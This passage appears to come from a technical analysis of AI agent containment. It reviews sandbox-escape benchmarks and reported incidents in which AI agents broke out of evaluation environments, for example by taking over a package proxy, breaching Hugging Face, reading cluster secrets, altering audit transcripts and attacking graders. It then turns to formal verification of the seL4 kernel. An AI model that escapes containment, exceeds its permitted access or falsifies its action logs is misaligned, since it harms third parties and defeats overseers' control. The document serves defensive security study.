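where E means the average over sandboxes. The right-hand side, which uses the pooled rate, is therefore an upper limit. In an extreme case, 2 percent of sandboxes have a flaw that the agent always exploits and the rest have none. The average rate per attempt is still 2 percent, but 100 attempts on one sandbox succeed only 2 percent of the time. Running a thousand identical sandboxes doesn't spread this risk, because they all have the flaw or all lack it.

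That limit assumes that p stays fixed during the attempts, but an agent that learns from its failures raises p. Success also depends on the length of each attempt. Marchand and colleagues found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase added a similar number of percentage points. On some tasks, every successful run needed about the same amount of work, so a hundred short attempts might all fail where one long attempt would succeed. They therefore warn against treating a lack of successes at one budget as proof that a weakness is safe.

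If someone is monitoring the sandbox, a crash can prompt them to stop the agent before it escapes. Suppose, using invented figures, that each attempt has a 2 percent chance of escape and a 10 percent chance of crashing the sandbox, and that the operator stops the agent for good at the first crash. The agent's chance of escaping before a crash is then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10), or about 17 percent, even if it could otherwise keep trying indefinitely. The benchmark had no monitoring, so its results don't show how much this response would reduce the risk in practice.

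### Hypervisors and unknown flaws

Because the researchers planted the flaws, the benchmark measures only one factor in the risk:

chance of escape = chance that a usable flaw exists × chance that the agent finds and exploits it

The rates in the table estimate the second factor for old, well-known flaws. An operator who patches promptly and configures containers carefully reduces the first factor, but the benchmark doesn't measure by how much. The benchmark also excludes hypervisor escapes, attacks on hardware, and attempts to persuade the people running the test. The agents were simple and had no web search, so better-equipped ones might score higher. Telling Opus 4.5 which weakness was present roughly doubled its success rate on hard tasks, but the same help made little difference to GPT-5 at larger budgets.

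*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is another benchmark, with a much larger collection of 898 real vulnerabilities, 193 of them in the Linux kernel. The agent receives a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to produce a working attack. In the kernel tasks, it starts in a restricted process inside a virtual machine and must compromise that machine's kernel, which puts it in a position similar to that of an agent in a container.

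With standard defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 12 of the kernel flaws (6 percent) and GPT-5.5 on 22 (11 percent). Across all 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and GPT-5.5 on 120. Turning the defences on lowered the success rates substantially but not to zero. The kernel rates are far below Mythos Preview's 87 percent at level 5 of SandboxEscapeBench, where the flaws were fewer and better known and the budget was much larger. Wang and colleagues also reject any success that relies on a flaw other than the assigned one. That makes sense for measuring skill at exploitation, but an operator would count every way out. An evaluation using ExploitGym later led to a real breach.

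Neither benchmark asks an agent to escape from a virtual machine. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes an attempt by one of the security company's researchers to test exactly that. The researcher gave GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, the task of breaking out of an ordinary virtual machine on a Linux computer. KVM ran the virtual machine and a program called QEMU supplied its virtual devices. The post counts three escapes:

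1. The host's kernel was out of date, and the agent built an exploit for Januscape, the KVM flaw disclosed a few weeks before. The exploit locked up the host without completing the escape, so SandboxEscapeBench would have scored this as a failure.
2. After a kernel update, the agent combined two flaws in libslirp, a library that provides virtual machines with networking. The researcher's Debian release still contained both, and one of them had never received a CVE number.
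3. The researcher then rebuilt QEMU and libslirp from the latest source with as few features as possible. The agent combined four flaws, two in KVM and one each in QEMU and libslirp. Three were unknown at the time. Linux developers had already fixed the fourth, but the distribution had not adopted the fix because nobody had recognized it as a security matter.

Two of these escapes used bugs that had been fixed but had no security label, so an operator who installed only labelled security updates would have remained exposed to them.

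Configuration limited which attacks the agent could use. It found a flaw in QEMU's display code that was useless against a virtual machine without a display, and AppArmor blocked a route through the host's printing service. When the researcher had the agent attack Firecracker, it locked up the machine through kernel flaws that developers had already fixed upstream. It did not escape, but the researcher thought that more time might have changed the result. PwnEscape, which Yibelo's team found with a related model, confirms that a host running Firecracker can be compromised.

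The experiment proves that such escapes are possible but does not measure how often they succeed. It involved one computer, which ran an old Linux release and had its protections against processor flaws switched off. The agent also started on the host and logged in to the virtual machine from there, because the researcher expected crashes to interrupt it otherwise. There it could inspect the host's software, which an agent inside the virtual machine would have had to work out indirectly. A single success is still enough to support Trail of Bits' conclusion that it is no longer safe to assume an ordinary virtual machine will contain a capable agent.

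All these tests attack the place where an agent's commands run. Radway, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical*, instead examine the inference engine, the program that runs the model and handles all its input and output. In experiments on five popular engines, they showed that a model can work out which engine it is running on. They also describe a demonstration in which an attack starts in a compromised engine and gains control of the whole machine. The paper is a work in progress, but the engine belongs in the trusted base of any agent system, even one whose agent has no tools.

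Tests in which nobody asks for an attack are better evidence of what agents will do in ordinary use. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, attacked software suppliers without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These simulated attacks were not sandbox escapes, so the result does not show how often Astra would break out of a container. But it undermines the assumption that an agent will attack only when told to.

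## Incidents in which agents got past their containment

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, the benchmark of real vulnerabilities, when agents escaped the test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report describes how the environment was supposed to work, which parts failed, and what staff had noticed beforehand. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI ran both without the filters and instructions it adds to its products, so containment depended almost entirely on the enforcement stack.

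### The package proxy

Each run had its own container, with a command shell, Python and tools for installing packages. OpenAI controlled network access from outside the container, so an agent could not give itself a connection just by taking it over. Agents needed packages, but OpenAI did not want containers to contact public package servers directly, so it provided an internal proxy that fetched packages for them and kept copies. The proxy ran Artifactory, a commercial product from JFrog.

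The policy for these evaluations had at least two rules: agents must not reach the internet, and agents in different runs must not communicate. The proxy could connect to the internet, every container could connect to the proxy, and all the containers shared its storage. An attacker who controlled the proxy could therefore break both rules without breaking out of a container or bypassing a firewall. This made the proxy part of the enforcement stack, although OpenAI had installed it to supply packages.

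OpenAI used the proxy partly for security, to reduce direct outside access, but it also relied on the proxy product, Artifactory, to keep different users' activity apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) notes that Artifactory is not explicitly designed to do this. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI had also given many workloads the same credential for the proxy.

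Artifactory is far from the small mechanism Anderson wanted. It handles several kinds of package, stores container images and accepts plugins, and each of these functions gave agents something to attack. After the incident, the release notes for one Artifactory update listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI (Willison, 2026).

### Warnings from May to July

Agents had been misusing the proxy for two months. On May 8, an agent in a training run had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to get them through the proxy and failed, but left a file in the proxy's storage. Four days later, an agent in another run left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the credential OpenAI had given them. By May 26, agents were reaching the internet through a flaw in the proxy, partly by using information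 from the notes. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw some of the notes and forbidden connections.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run used another flaw to become administrators of the proxy. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to agents that were exchanging messages and moving through the network via the proxy. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents' heavy use put the proxy out of service, and responders then discovered that agents had administrative control of it.

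OpenAI rebuilt the proxy, withdrew the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the flaw and limited the requests that agents could make. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The repair worked against the routes OpenAI knew about, since three early attempts to get out through the rebuilt proxy failed. But less than two days after the rebuilt proxy came online, an agent reached an outside website through a different flaw. Containers could still reach the proxy and the proxy could still reach the internet, so a single remaining flaw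 could let an agent out.

### Which components fell and which held

| Date | Trusted component | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 8 | Package proxy | Fell: agents reached the internet through it |
| July 9 | Container boundary | Fell: two agents gained root in the virtual machine around their sandbox |
| July 9 | Outbound network controls | Held against a direct connection, but the proxy gave a way round |
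| From July 9 | The proxy's store of container images | Fell: agents replaced a trusted image, though OpenAI found no sign that any workload ran it |
| July 13 | The proxy's signing key | Fell: agents could issue themselves administrator credentials |
| July 19 | Linux kernel on a worker node | Fell: a publicly known flaw gave agents root |
| July 19 | Cluster management and the store of secrets | Fell: agents became administrators and read 956 secrets |
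| July 19 | Monitoring | Raised the alert that led OpenAI to stop the runs |

Agents reached the internet a day before any of them gained root in the virtual machine, so a perfect container would not have prevented the breach. The Stack, a technology news site, reported from OpenAI's early disclosures that the sandboxes' design was not the problem. This is right about how the agents got out, but the later technical report shows that the container boundary also failed.

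The outbound controls worked as OpenAI had designed them to. When an agent with root in the virtual machine tried to connect to the internet, the controls blocked it. The agent then went through the proxy, which the controls had to leave open so that agents could install packages.

From there, agents collected credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained root on at least one production machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a container belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base. The agents had root in that container, but Modal says that its own platform and isolation held, meaning that the agents did not get out of it.

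The July 19 events were separate from the path to Hugging Face. The kernel flaw gave agents root on a worker node, one of the machines that run containers in OpenAI's cluster. In another run that day, agents found key material that earlier agents had left in the proxy's storage and used it to regain administrator access. Agents could then change the network boundary, and they created entry points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal system to the internet.

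Monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In between, agents read the secrets and gained root on the worker node.

### OpenAI's conclusion and changes

OpenAI concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust" and that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls. Independence is the harder requirement to meet. OpenAI already had a container, a virtual machine, outbound controls and a proxy, but an agent could reach the internet without defeating all four. Defeating either the outbound controls or the proxy was enough, so the proxy added a way for containment to fail.

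On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, required a microVM for every workload in the affected environment, and at first denied all outbound connections. It also cut off access to Artifactory and later removed it from that environment. By July 25, it had stopped all training and use of the research model. The microVMs strengthen the boundary that failed on July 9, but only the network changes and the removal of Artifactory closed the route agents took to Hugging Face.

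Like some research prototypes, OpenAI's longer-term design assumes that any workload, service or machine may be compromised. High-risk code must run in a virtual machine, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and a separate set for the cluster. OpenAI is adding protections to stop compromised services from changing those controls. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxed code can reach.

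Other changes are meant to help people notice and react sooner. Automated monitors scan the models' written reasoning and alert staff, whom OpenAI expects to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this estimate knowing what to look for. In June, staff received an alert but let the run continue, so the new rule about pausing may matter more than the new monitors.

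### METR's investigation

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others, so hundreds of agents could learn from one agent's failure.

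METR and OpenAI disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to understand the program that scored their answers. Many had tasks that could not be completed. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not implemented any such check, so a designer would have had little chance of predicting that agents would attack another company to defeat one.

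The accounts also conflict over whether agents altered the records of their own actions. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR found that agents had taken control of the component that carries out their commands, so a transcript could show one command while another ran. On METR's account, then, the audit record was another trusted component that agents compromised. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained such substitutions. The ones METR found were small, obvious tests, but it cannot rule out subtler ones. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI is referring to different logs or different runs.

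METR confirms only part of OpenAI's report. OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, which excludes the events in May and the compromise of July 19. The agreed scope also excluded how well the safeguards worked. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the transcripts, and acknowledges that it might not have noticed if the model had misled it. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI therefore remains the main source of information about which components failed, although JFrog's list of vulnerabilities supports OpenAI's account of the proxy.

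METR's evidence suggests that OpenAI's containment did not end the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. METR thinks some outside process killed them but doesn't know which. Fortune (2026) reports a suggestion that OpenAI may have shut down the evaluations without realizing what the agents were doing. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

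### Exploited, misconfigured or allowed

Several other AI developers disclosed incidents in the following months. News reports often group them together as escapes, but they belong to three classes:

- An agent exploited a flaw in a trusted component.
- Somebody had misconfigured a trusted component, so it did not enforce the intended policy.
- The policy allowed the action, although the operator did not want it.

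An agent can get past its containment through an exploit, a misconfiguration, or an action the policy allows, but only an exploit compromises the enforcement stack. After a misconfiguration, one of the guarantee's conditions is false before the agent starts, so the agent has nothing to defeat. When the policy allows the action, every component may be working correctly and the guarantee may hold as written.

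| Incident | What let the agent act | Class |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Flaws in the package proxy | Exploited |
| OpenAI's worker node, July | A known kernel flaw | Exploited |
| OpenAI training run, September | A way past a filter on name lookups | Exploited or misconfigured |
| Anthropic, three incidents from April | An open internet connection | Misconfigured |
| Meta, disclosed in August | An open internet connection | Misconfigured |
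| Google, May | Internet access during a test | Probably misconfigured |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki, from May | A read-only rule that did not stop writing | Misconfigured |
| AISI test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Internet access without stated limits | Allowed |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and a police website, July | A task that involved acting on real websites | Allowed |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes clear misconfigurations. The security company Irregular ran hacking exercises in which the prompt told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it with access. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name online, and took credentials from it. It also gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's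 data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic notes that Claude used an open path, unlike OpenAI's models, which had exploited an unknown vulnerability.

In the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), a spokesperson for Irregular says that Meta's incident involved the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. Google's Gemini also hacked three companies during tests that Irregular ran. The Associated Press explains how Gemini got into the companies' systems but not how it got online, so misconfiguration is likely but unconfirmed. Irregular, an outside contractor, was in the TCB of at least two developers, which made its test environment a source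 of common-cause failure across companies. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped.

In the wiki incident, the rule in force differed from the one OpenAI intended. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), OpenAI meant the agents to read the internet but not write to it. The agents found that they could write to an obscure programming wiki, used it as a message board, and kept posting after its administrator began deleting their pages.

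OpenAI's September incident is harder to classify as an exploit or a misconfiguration. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an agent reached the internet from a training sandbox. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) adds that the agent bypassed a filter on name lookups and queried an outside chatbot. This was an exploit if the filter's code had a flaw, but a misconfiguration if the filter did not cover the route the agent used, as with one of Docker's network rules. The incident happened two months after OpenAI began tightening its network controls. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and later resumed it without giving them any internet access, as Mint's *Why OpenAI Is Blocking Its AI From Accessing The Internet* reports.

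No improvement to a sandbox would have prevented the incidents that the policy allowed. In a test by AISI, agents had open internet access, but nobody had told them explicitly how they could use it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, trying to find a way into a simulated network, registered accounts with outside services and reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. The remedy in both cases is a narrower policy, such as a list of permitted sites or a ban on submitting forms.

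A single environment can fail in more than one way. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in the proxy in June and July, but they had started the message board in May using a shared credential and shared storage, without exploiting a flaw. Other agents, which were permitted to use the web, found exposed Hugging Face credentials there and used them to create a repository. Fixing every bug in Artifactory would not have prevented either the message board or the use of the exposed credentials.

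### How often containment fails

These cases show that agents get past containment in practice, not only in benchmarks that ask them to escape, and they show what kinds of failure allow it. They don't show how often it happens. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six that had affected real organizations, or about one in 23,500. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 percent, in what appears to be the AISI test described above.

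The second rate is almost 2,000 times the first, but they measure different things. Anthropic counted break-ins at real organizations, out of a large set of runs in which a connection might have been available. AISI's agents had a connection from the start, and its count includes milder actions. Neither rate is the chance that an enforcement layer fails. The runs are not independent either. Four of the six break-ins Anthropic counted affected the same company through the same mistake, and the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were sharing their discoveries. Each group is closer to a single event for the purpose of estimating how often containment fails.

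The number of known incidents also depends on who looked for them. Hugging Face announced its intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic reviewed its transcripts only after OpenAI's disclosure. It found incidents dating back to April that the two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed. Google confirmed its May incidents in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that the first two disclosures did "not establish an industry pattern". The later disclosures make a pattern more likely, though several involve the same contractor and the same kind of test.

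Most of these accounts come from the organizations whose containment failed, and those organizations have reasons to present the failures favourably. METR has called for independent investigations that would examine root causes and whether a developer's planned fixes would work. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

Nearly all the incidents happened during training or testing, often when hacking was the assigned task and the usual safeguards were off. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its products can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would attack its sandbox, but better evidence about the trusted components, because a flaw in a package proxy exists whether the agent with access to it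 is being tested or working for a customer.

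## What a formal proof of an enforcement layer covers

Tests and incidents can reveal a flaw in a trusted component, but they cannot show that it has no others. A formal proof can do so, within limits that its authors have to state. Engineers write down precisely what a program should do, then construct a mathematical proof that it does so and have a computer check the proof. The best-documented case for an operating system is seL4, the small kernel that Biggs and colleagues compared with Linux.

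### How the seL4 proof works

Gerwin Klein, Kevin Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues reported the proof in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). They described the same kernel at three levels of detail:

- The abstract specification gives the effect of every system call but not the method. When the kernel has to choose which program runs next, this level allows any program that is ready, or none.
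- The executable specification fixes the methods and data structures. Here the kernel searches its queues for the ready program with the highest priority. The team wrote this level as a prototype in the language Haskell, and a tool translated it for the proof software, Isabelle/HOL.
- The C code is what a compiler turns into the running kernel. At this level the queues are linked lists, and the kernel changes them by rewriting pointers.

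The team proved that each level refines the one above it, which means that the lower level can do only what the upper level allows. To prove this, they defined a relation R that pairs each state s of the lower level with a state σ of the upper level that represents it. They then showed, for every possible step, that

if R(σ, s) and s → s′, then some σ′ exists with σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′).

If the C code and the specification start in paired states, the specification allows a matching step for every step the C code takes, and their states stay paired however long the code runs. Refinement is also transitive. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code refines the abstract specification.

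An engineer can then study the abstract specification and apply the results to the C code. This works for any property of the form "if this is true before a call, that is true after it". The specification is about a third of the size of the C code when both are written in Isabelle's notation.

The proof also covers hostile programs. In the proof's model, a user program can change any memory it can access, in any way, and call the kernel with any arguments. If the assumptions hold, no sequence of calls can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or overflow one of its buffers. Because the theorem covers all possible programs, it doesn't weaken as agents improve. Escape tests cannot provide this kind of evidence, since a container that withstood last year's agents may fail against this year's.

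### What the proof took

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| C code in the kernel | 8,700 lines, of which 7,500 verified |
| Assembly code, not verified | 600 lines |
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines |
| Proof | 200,000 lines |
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Proof work specific to seL4 | 11 person-years |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 person-years |

The count of verified lines comes from Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4. The group says the printed proof would make a stack of paper about half a metre high. Heiser says the proofs had grown to well over a million lines by 2026, as the team added theorems and processor types.

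Before the team began verifying the C code, student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in it. The proof uncovered another 144 that testing had missed. Most were typos, misread specifications, or places where someone had forgotten to update the code, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case, the hardware reported "no interrupt" with a special value, but one line of code checked for zero instead.

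Changes that affect the whole kernel take a lot of work to re-verify. Adding a system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to prove. Adding single-use permissions for replying to a message affected less than 5 percent of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke rules that the rest of the proof relied on. Developers change Linux many times a day, so if its changes took that much work to re-verify, a proof of Linux would soon no longer cover the current code.

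### Integrity and confidentiality

The refinement proof establishes only that the kernel follows its specification, which could itself be insecure. The team therefore proved separate theorems about security. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, a page by the organization that supports the kernel, describes the two that matter most for a sandbox:

- **Integrity:** a program cannot modify data unless its access rights permit it.
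- **Confidentiality:** a program cannot learn information from another program without authorization.

Confidentiality doesn't follow from refinement alone. Suppose the specification lets the kernel run either of two waiting programs next. A kernel that chose between them based on one bit of a secret key would still refine the specification, because both choices are allowed. But anyone who could see which program ran would learn the bit. A proof of confidentiality therefore has to compare pairs of runs that differ only in the secret and show that they look the same to an observer.

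Both theorems depend on the system's configuration. For integrity, components that are supposed to be isolated must not have write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between groups of programs that the kernel schedules separately. If an engineer gave an agent's component access to the whole disk, as Cowork's file share reportedly did on the Mac, seL4 would correctly allow the agent to use that access, and the integrity theorem would still be true. For some versions of the kernel, a verified program sets up access rights from a written description, but someone still has to write that description correctly.

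### What the proof assumes

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the theorems' assumptions. The table combines that list with the limits Heiser gives.

| Left to trust | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The C compiler and linker | No longer assumed where a further proof covers the binary |
| Assembly code | Assumed correct; about 340 lines on Arm |
| Boot code | Assumed correct; about 1,200 lines |
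| The processor, its caches and its address-translation buffers | Assumed to work and to be managed correctly |
| Devices that write to memory directly | Assumed absent or well behaved |
| Leaks through timing | Outside the confidentiality theorem |
| More than one processor core | Proof in progress |

The main assumption the team has since eliminated is that the compiler is correct. Separate tools prove that the compiled binary behaves as the proof about the C code assumed. In 2009 the security theorems covered only a high-level model of access control, which nobody had yet connected to the code. That connection now exists, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors is complete. Sillitoe (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, still lists unverified start-up code and a simplified cache model as limits.

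The assumption about devices is important for servers because a network card can write directly to memory, bypassing the protection that the kernel sets up for programs. Hardware called an IOMMU can limit which memory a device reaches, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified version of the kernel takes it into account. The Foundation says the theorems hold only if the drivers for devices that write directly to memory are also verified.

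In July 2026, two of the assumptions turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a flaw that let a program with enough rights over memory crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm processors by requesting cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped. The flaw was in every earlier version, including verified ones, because the proof had assumed that cache operations were correct. A less serious flaw let one program overwrite a value in another's processor register. It was in the code that switches between programs, which the proof had also assumed to be correct.

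Neither flaw contradicts the theorem. Klein, Heiser and colleagues had written that the kernel can never crash "as long as our assumptions hold". In the formula (A and C1 and … and Cn) → P, one of the conditions was false, so the kernel could have both a correct proof and a critical flaw.

An unverified version of seL4 had a worse flaw. On 64-bit x86 processors, which most servers use, a hostile virtual machine could run code inside the kernel if the program supplying its virtual devices cooperated. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) records an earlier flaw in the same area that could crash the kernel. seL4's verified configurations include x86, but without support for virtual machines. An operator who put agents in virtual machines on an x86 server running seL4 would therefore have no proof for the part that confined them.

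64-bit Arm is a better match. Its functional correctness proof covers the processor mode that hypervisors use, and according to an abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), the security proofs now include virtual processors. But these theorems are about a kernel running on one core, and a cloud server has dozens. Knowing that a system runs on seL4 is therefore not enough to tell whether any theorem applies.

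A verified kernel stays in the TCB under the definition used for agent sandboxes, because its failure would still break the policy. Heiser, by contrast, writes that verification "takes the kernel out of the TCB" because nobody has to trust what has been proved. The proof is good evidence that most of the kernel is trustworthy, but the cache flaw shows that the proof doesn't cover the whole kernel.

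### A true theorem and a broken policy

Even if every assumption holds, the specification may leave out something the policy needs. Suppose an agent may write only to the folder /work/project. A small checker sees each requested path before the kernel does and either accepts or refuses it. Engineers prove this theorem about the checker:

accepts(p) → clean(p) begins with "/work/project/"

Here p is any string, and clean(p) is p with steps such as "go up one folder" removed. The proof rules out the usual tricks that rely on odd spellings of a path.

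The agent now creates a symbolic link, a small file that redirects to another file, from /work/project/notes to /home/dev/settings. This is allowed because the link is inside the project folder. The agent then asks to write to /work/project/notes. The checker accepts the string, the kernel follows the link, and the developer's settings change. The theorem is true and the kernel has behaved as documented, but the agent has written outside the folder.

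The policy concerns files and the theorem concerns strings. If F is the state of the file system and opens(p, F) is the file the kernel actually opens, the policy requires

accepts(p) → opens(p, F) is in the project folder

The theorem implies the policy only if every path that appears to be inside the folder leads to a file inside it. That condition fails once F contains the agent's link.

Proving the second statement is harder than it looks. The agent can change F between the check and the write, just as a guest could change what a name referred to in Docker's relay, so F must be the state at the moment of opening. Linux can open a file and refuse any route out of a given folder in one operation. This closes the gap, but the proof then depends on the kernel's path lookup. Even then, a file can have two ordinary names, known as hard links. If the developer's settings file has a second name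 inside the project folder, the agent can change the file without following any redirection. Ruling out each of these cases requires someone to know about the relevant feature of file systems and include it in the specification, because the proof software cannot detect that it is missing.

Klein, Heiser and colleagues anticipated this criticism, conceding that a cynic might say their proof only shows that the code has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They answered that the specification is shorter and uses simpler concepts, so it is easier to examine, and that proof eliminates whole classes of programming errors. Proving further properties of the specification, such as integrity, narrows the gap between the specification and what people expect of the system, but cannot close it because those expectations are informal.

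### What testing found in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three verified systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several machines have to keep shared data consistent even when messages arrive late or get lost. Using code review and testing, the team found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results:

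| Where the bugs lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network, files and operating system | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

The team found no bugs in the protocols the machines use to coordinate, although such bugs are common in unverified systems. The proofs had worked where they applied. The 16 bugs the team did find were concentrated in a small part of the trusted code, so the team could build a testing tool for that part. The tool detected 13 of them.

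Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) reached a similar result for compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They compiled randomly generated C programs with several compilers, compared the results, and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof that its output preserves the meaning of the source program. The errors they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover. Some were in the unverified code that first reads the C program. Others arose because the formal description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction.

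The seL4 Foundation quotes the study's finding that, in the verified middle of the compiler, the bugs "found in all other compilers are absent", after a search that used about six years of processor time. A failed search is weak evidence by itself, but here a proof explains why it failed.

The seL4 Foundation similarly knows of no functional correctness defect in seL4's verified code since 2009, although it has found small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out. The Foundation has a stake in that record, but it publishes seL4's critical flaws, and anyone can inspect the code and proofs. In all three cases, most of the mistakes were where verified code interacts with files, networks and hardware. Shared folders, relays and network rules are similar points of interaction, and several of the flaws that researchers found in Cowork and Docker Sandboxes were there.

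### An unproved checker inside Linux

eBPF lets people load small programs into the running Linux kernel, where they can monitor or filter what other programs do. Before the kernel accepts a program, the eBPF verifier works through the program's possible paths and tracks the range of values each variable could have. If a program reads entry i of a table with eight entries, the verifier accepts the program only if its analysis shows that i is always between 0 and 7. The kernel then runs the program with few further checks.

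Safety therefore depends on the verifier's arithmetic, for which there is no complete proof. If the verifier concludes that i is at most 7 when i could be 200, the program can read or change kernel memory outside the table. The verifier has made such errors several times. In one case, published in 2021 (CVE-2021-3490), it computed wrong ranges after certain 32-bit operations, which allowed a program to take over the kernel. *Airlock* cites logic errors in this verifier among its reasons for not relying on the host kernel. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* reported that Anthropic's researchers had found more.

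On most current Linux systems, only privileged users may load eBPF programs, so an agent in an ordinary container usually cannot exploit such a flaw directly. An operator loses that protection by giving the agent more privileges or by letting a service load programs that the agent has influenced. Because AgentKernel relies on the eBPF subsystem, it also relies on a checker that has repeatedly accepted programs it should have refused.

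### The compiler underneath the proof

A proof about source code also does not cover what the compiler does with that code. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) describes a compiler altered in two ways. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it makes that program accept an extra, secret password. When it compiles a new copy of the compiler, it adds both alterations to the copy. The attacker can then remove both alterations from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads the source of either program will find nothing wrong, but each new compiler will still pass the alterations on. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from using untrusted code.

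If someone altered a compiler in this way to target a verified sandbox, the theorem about the sandbox's source would still be true, but the running program would behave differently. The proof about seL4's binary addresses this problem because it covers the compiler's output and so doesn't rely on trusting the compiler. An added instruction that changed the kernel's behaviour should make the proof fail.

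The answer applies only to some configurations and only to C code that the original proof covered. It also depends on other tools, including Isabelle/HOL and two automatic solvers, which were themselves compiled. An attacker would have to subvert these tools as well to conceal the particular change to the kernel, which is much harder than altering one compiler. Isabelle can also export a proof for a small separate program to check. An operator who has the right binary still needs a way to learn whether a remote machine is running it, which is the purpose of attestation.

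Ordinary compiler mistakes are more likely than Thompson's attack. The seL4 Foundation records a workaround for a version of the GCC compiler that mistranslated the call a program uses to give up its turn on the processor. According to Help Net Security, the searches that found the new eBPF flaws also found a bug in the Rust compiler. Several newer designs, including PunkGo, rely on that compiler to enforce memory safety.

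### Verified hypervisors and security monitors

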